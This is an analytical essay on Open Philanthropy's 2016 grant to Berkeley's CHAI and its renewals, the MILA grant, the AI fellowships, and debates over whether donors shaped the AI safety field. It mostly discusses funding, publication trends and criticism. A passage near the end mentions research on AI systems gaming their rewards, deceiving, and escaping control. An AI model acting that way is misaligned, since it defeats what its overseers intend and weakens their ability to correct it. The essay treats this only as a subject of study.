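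Open Philanthropy limited some of its other grants because it thought the recipients would be stronger with more funders. It paid about 75% of the budget of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which works on preventing pandemics, and left the rest to others. Its farm-animal programme limited some grants for the same reason. The Long-Term Future Fund often tried to pay only a "fair share" of an established group's budget, partly to encourage the group to find several funders.

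The usual defense of relying on one large donor is that a neglected field has no alternative at first. This is convincing for 2016, when no other large donor was apparent and insisting that others share the cost could have delayed the center for years.

The reply is weaker for the 2021 renewal, because Tallinn had just shown that he would give. Open Philanthropy could have made part of the renewal depend on CHAI raising money elsewhere, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund now does with some of its grants. But the center was struggling to spend what it had, and fundraising would have taken time from Russell and a small staff.

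### Donors in 2025 and 2026

Open Philanthropy was probably still CHAI's main funder in 2025, since the renewal ran until about January 2026. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships* also lists a two-year grant of $1,050,000 to BERI for CHAI interns' stipends, software and computing. Open Philanthropy changed that grant's amount in May 2025. It does not appear to have announced another renewal for the center itself.

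Tallinn seems to have shifted his funding to other projects. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendations for 2025 and 2026 don't name CHAI, though he gave $365,000 in 2024 for the work of Emma Pierson, one of the center's newer faculty members. In 2026 he supported a healthcare AI project and a workshop at Berkeley. Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* still includes CHAI, but the page covers grants back to 2016 and doesn't show a recent one.

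The two main sources of money for AI safety also overlap more than they used to. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the Berkeley grant, joined Tallinn in 2026 as a donor through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the two men now support dozens of the same groups.

Many more donors fund AI safety now than in 2016, but much of their money goes to independent nonprofits. One of these is FAR.AI, where Gleave went after CHAI. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announced commitments secured in 2025 from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others. The total is well above the $17.7 million that Open Philanthropy has given directly to CHAI since 2016.

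## What did the grant tell machine-learning academics?

A machine-learning researcher who heard about the Berkeley center in 2016 could have concluded that AI safety was a respectable subject, that it had funding, and that a student could build a career on it. Few academics seem to have acted on this quickly. In 2020 only about one in 200 papers at leading AI conferences dealt with safety, and the big increase came later, after AI had become far more capable.

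### What researchers thought beforehand

In early 2016 Open Philanthropy asked 35 AI researchers with whom it had no strong ties to discuss its plans, and 25 had done so by May, when Karnofsky reported the results. About three-quarters of these conversations were with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private labs, and the rest were with students and junior researchers. The staff sought out critics but met fewer strong sceptics than they expected. Most of the researchers had not thought much about the risks, and those with opinions generally supported Open Philanthropy's aims.

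Karnofsky wrote that a few high-profile researchers had declined to talk, and that they might have been highly sceptical. Of the 25 who did talk, he counted only "a couple" as highly sceptical. If that means two, they made up 8%. If all ten who didn't talk were also highly sceptical, the share among the 35 would be 34%. The true figure was probably in between, since some of the ten may just have been busy. Open Philanthropy also didn't choose the 35 at random, so even if all of them had talked, their answers would not have shown what the whole field thought.

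The researchers also had little reason to object. They were speaking in confidence to a funder that planned to spend money on their subject, and they could approve of its plans without committing to anything. The conversations are fairly good evidence that academics would tolerate a safety center, but weak evidence that they would want to work in one.

Some prominent researchers were openly dismissive. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, was "pretty dismissive of the whole issue" in about 2014, according to someone who spoke to him at a conference and wrote about the conversation in a 2017 online discussion, *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*.

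Others worried about funding. In slides from January 2017, published by the Future of Life Institute (2017), Russell listed reasons people gave for ignoring the risks, including that mentioning them "might be bad for funding". He answered with the examples of nuclear power, genetically modified crops, tobacco and global warming, presumably because keeping quiet about risks had not served those industries well. His own center was a simpler counterexample, since he had talked about the risks for years and had just received $5.5 million.

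### How universities and the press described the center

Open Philanthropy listed the grant under global catastrophic risks, but much of the launch publicity sounded milder. Cornell's announcement, *Teaching human values to artificial intelligences* (Steele, 2016), was about machines that make decisions compatible with human values. Its examples included a self-driving car deciding whether to overtake, and computers that manage air traffic or make medical decisions. Bart Selman, one of the two Cornell professors who joined the center, said that if people structured such decisions properly, "the horrors we've seen in the movies won't happen".

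Khan's Los Angeles Times article *Could artificial intelligence help humanity?* (2016) covered the center alongside a new one at the University of Southern California, where researchers were using AI to reduce poaching and to slow the spread of HIV among homeless young people. Khan wrote that, according to experts, an AI takeover was "nowhere on the horizon". Russell explained the problem with the story of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and starved because his food did too. Neither Steele nor Khan mentioned Open Philanthropy.

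Carmichael's article, *How UC Berkeley's New Center Could Prevent a Military A.I. Apocalypse*, did name the funder and was more alarming. But Selman, whom Carmichael interviewed, said that many researchers considered the risk manageable. The most concrete danger he saw was an arms race in autonomous weapons. Selman was one of the center's investigators, but its research topics had little to do with weapons.

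The milder description probably helped the center. Karnofsky feared that publicity about the risks would turn researchers who opposed regulation against the whole subject. Nobody hid the larger concern, since Open Philanthropy's write-up was public and Russell told Khan that he was mainly interested in "long-term questions".

The drawback was that people could adopt the label "AI safety" without sharing the funder's purpose. The label now covers a wide range of work. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers found by November 2023. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training data. Such work makes AI more reliable but has little to do with losing control of it. However, the search terms included "robust", which was bound to bring in many such papers, and the Berkeley center and its publicity probably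 had no influence on most of these researchers.

### Did AI safety become respectable?

Machine-learning academics build their careers on papers at the main conferences, so those papers are a good measure of respectability. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences by their titles and abstracts. The share about safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. The conferences also nearly tripled in size, so the number of safety papers rose from about 35 a year to about 1,300.

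Their count starts four years after CHAI's launch, so it doesn't show whether the number of safety papers rose soon after the launch. But 35 papers is few for a supposedly established subject. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) described AI safety as "still a nascent research community" with no independent conference, although safety workshops had become a regular part of the big conferences. That suggests the field was getting some attention by then but still had only a small place in the main programme.

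CHAI took some of the credit for what progress there was. In 2022 Russell reported that the center had aimed most of its papers at the most selective mainstream conferences, so that its ideas would not stay within a "small and cloistered AI safety community". He believed these papers had "helped to establish AI safety as a respectable field within mainstream AI", but offered no evidence beyond the papers. Their acceptance shows that reviewers respected the work, which they could have done without sharing the concern behind it.

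Two academics remember the period less favourably. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, recalled in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compared their attitude to people's suspicion of someone trying to recruit them to a religion. If they are right, CHAI published at the best conferences for years without changing most academics' minds. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments.

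Law schools had hurried to copy the Olin centers, but in 2021 CHAI still had no close equivalent at another university. CHAI's subject has since spread mostly through ordinary departments, as individual professors and their students took it up.

### Money for a deep-learning lab

In July 2017, eleven months after the Berkeley grant, Open Philanthropy recommended $2.4 million over four years for safety research at the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms (MILA), one of the leading academic deep-learning labs. Of this, $1.6 million was for Bengio and his colleagues at the Université de Montréal, and $800,000 was for Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup at McGill University (Open Philanthropy, *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms*, 2017).

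This grant reached people Russell might not have reached. Open Philanthropy understood that many of the most talented machine-learning researchers spent time in Bengio's lab before moving to other universities or to companies. If some of them became interested in safety there, they would take that interest with them.

Open Philanthropy thought the lab was already fairly well funded. The professors said they could use $400,000 a year for Bengio's group and $200,000 a year for Pineau and Precup, and Open Philanthropy based the grant on those figures. *Google Is Stepping Up Its Giving for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports that Google had given a team at the lab $3.36 million the previous November. Researchers with that much support could do without a safety grant that didn't interest them, so their acceptance is better evidence of interest than a poorer lab's would be.

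There is little sign that the Berkeley grant changed Bengio's mind. Commenters in the 2017 online discussion credited a Future of Life Institute conference that year and Krueger, then a student of Bengio's, who ran AI safety meetings at MILA. CHAI may have helped indirectly, since Russell presented the center in slides from that January, which seem to come from the same conference. But according to the commenters, colleagues persuaded Bengio before the money came.

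Dewey reported in 2017 that finding common ground with AI researchers had been easier than expected. Academics gave talks about alignment at an Open Philanthropy workshop, and he thought they "quickly jumped on board". However, the guests were grantees and potential grantees, who had good reason to find common ground with the funder. Open Philanthropy was evidently satisfied with MILA, because its *Mila AI Safety Research* describes a further recommendation of $2 million over two years for safety research there.

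### Fellowships and careers

Open Philanthropy began paying doctoral students directly in 2018, through the Open Phil AI Fellowship.

| Year | Fellows | Applicants | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | More than 180 | $1,135,000 |
| 2019 | 8 | More than 175 | $2,325,000 |
| 2020 | 10 | More than 380 | $2,300,000 |
| 2021 | 4 | 397 | $1,000,000 |
| 2022 | 11 | – | $1,840,000 |

The first row comes from Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2018), and the others come from Open Philanthropy's announcements for 2019, 2020, 2021 and 2022. For 2021, Good Ventures instead lists five fellows and $1.3 million. The five classes add up to 40 students and $8.6 million, or about one and a half times the size of the first Berkeley grant.

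The fellowship offered students much of what a center could, without requiring them to work for a particular professor. Open Philanthropy gave fellows a "broad mandate" to decide which research was most valuable and planned to bring them together once or twice a year. One of the first fellows, Aditi Raghunathan at Stanford, wanted to make machine learning provably reliable and fair.

Open Philanthropy also looked for applicants outside the existing safety community. Bergal (2021), in *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, advertised the fellowship to the Women in Machine Learning mailing list. It offered up to five years of support, including tuition, fees and $40,000 a year for living expenses, and students who already had funding could apply. At least one department treated the award as an academic honour. The University of Oxford's *DPhil student Ruth Fong selected as AI Fellow* noted that Fong was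 one of just seven people chosen worldwide.

The number of applicants more than doubled between 2018 and 2021. That is weak evidence of interest in safety, because a scholarship this generous would attract students in almost any subject. Applicants had to want to make the long-term effects of AI a central focus of their research, but they could easily claim this without meaning it.

Demand for training in alignment research has grown much more since then. MATS, a programme that matches new alignment researchers with mentors, received about 20 times as many applications in 2025 as three years earlier, according to Transformer, and is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. But many of the jobs are outside universities. An average computer science doctoral stipend is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI, and Krueger said many researchers feel they must join a company to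 work on the best models. A student today might reasonably see a university as the place to train for a job elsewhere, whereas in 2016 the center's supporters could present it as the natural place for a career in safety.

### Did donors decide what counted as AI safety?

The best-known academic criticism of field-building in AI safety is *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024). They argue that people interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and human extinction have merged into one community with shared values and its own ways of deciding what is true. In their account, large donations, including some to academic research groups, help the community grow, and its members then carry its ideas into companies, universities and government.

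They studied how the community maintains itself through four activities: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. This method is good for showing how people come to share assumptions, but less suited to showing what donors caused, which would require comparing funded researchers with similar unfunded ones. The four activities did not include university centers, so the study has little direct bearing on CHAI. Ahmed has since begun an interview study, according to UC Santa Cruz (2025).

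Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* quotes the editors of the journal issue in which the study appeared, who made the broader charge that the "power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists" seemed to limit what people could say in mainstream computer science publications.

Silva and Oduro also criticise the influence of money, and argue that safety researchers neglect harms that people already suffer. Of the safety papers they found, 11% mentioned direct harm to society, compared with 78% of the papers on AI ethics. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. Part of this gap follows from their method, because they put each paper in a single category and defined research on discrimination as ethics. But they based their definition of safety on how institutions use the word, and they object to that usage.

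In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) put the objection in philosophical terms. They think most safety researchers would agree that their field includes any work meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI. But in practice, people often treat research on some of those harms as marginal or as not safety research at all.

One reply is that the field is broader than its critics suppose. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found a wide range of practical work on current systems, most of which can be justified without appealing to extinction risk. Their review is good evidence that no donor controlled everything researchers called safety. But it excluded forum posts and most preprints, where the community that Ahmed and colleagues describe publishes much of its work, so the two studies largely cover different people.

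Another reply is that donors added questions without taking any away. Critics answer that talent, money and attention are limited. Roytburg and Miller (2025) call this the "distraction argument" in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, and also describe the other side's complaint that calls for justice or inclusivity are often too vague for an engineer to act on. In their analysis of papers from twelve conferences, 83% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. This doesn't show that donors caused the split, since researchers in any specialty tend to write with one another, but it does mean that few people were in a position to challenge both groups' assumptions.

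Open Philanthropy probably did little to change what Russell studied, and its influence came from choosing to fund him. A donor can shape a field without persuading anyone if it funds more students to work with professors who already agree with it.

The Montreal grant put more direct pressure on a professor to consider the funder's taste in research as well as his own. Open Philanthropy wanted Bengio to be free to change his plans, but it also wrote that it would probably not renew the grant if he spent half or more of the money on directions it did not find promising.

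The history of interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, shows how hard it is to measure such influence. In a 2024 paper that Transformer quotes, Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked about why academics were taking up one branch of it: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Yet *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that interpretability had received about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. That total probably misses work that companies or broader grants paid for, but it is still some evidence that researchers were following more than donors' money. (Transformer's own main funder is Coefficient Giving, the former Open Philanthropy, which didn't stop it from publishing a critical article about the field's dependence on a few donors.)

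### Separating the grant from the rise of AI

Advances in AI would have given researchers reasons to study safety even if CHAI had never existed. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found that the number of safety papers had grown since 2016, when CHAI launched, and assumed that deep learning was part of the reason. In 2016 researchers had to imagine the systems in which deception or loss of control might occur, but by 2025 they could study these problems in systems that hundreds of millions of people used.

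A competing cause that summer was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a June 2016 paper that Roytburg and Miller credit with turning philosophers' worries into a technical agenda. It described five problems, including how to stop a system from gaming its reward and how to supervise it when checking its work takes a lot of effort. Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers helped write it. A student in any department could start on one of these problems without a center or a grant.

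Later funding makes the grant's effect even harder to judge, and nobody could isolate the effect of $5.5 million from 2016 in the 2025 totals. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving has committed more than $205 million to work on transformative AI since January 2024, about 37 times the first Berkeley grant. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* says that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023.

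The early years are a better place to look for the grant's effect. The leading conferences then accepted only about 35 safety papers a year, so a center with some 25 doctoral students could have produced a noticeable share of them. The center's graduates were also among the few people qualified to supervise later students. The most useful evidence would be the reasons people gave for entering the field between 2016 and 2020, before chatbots made it famous.
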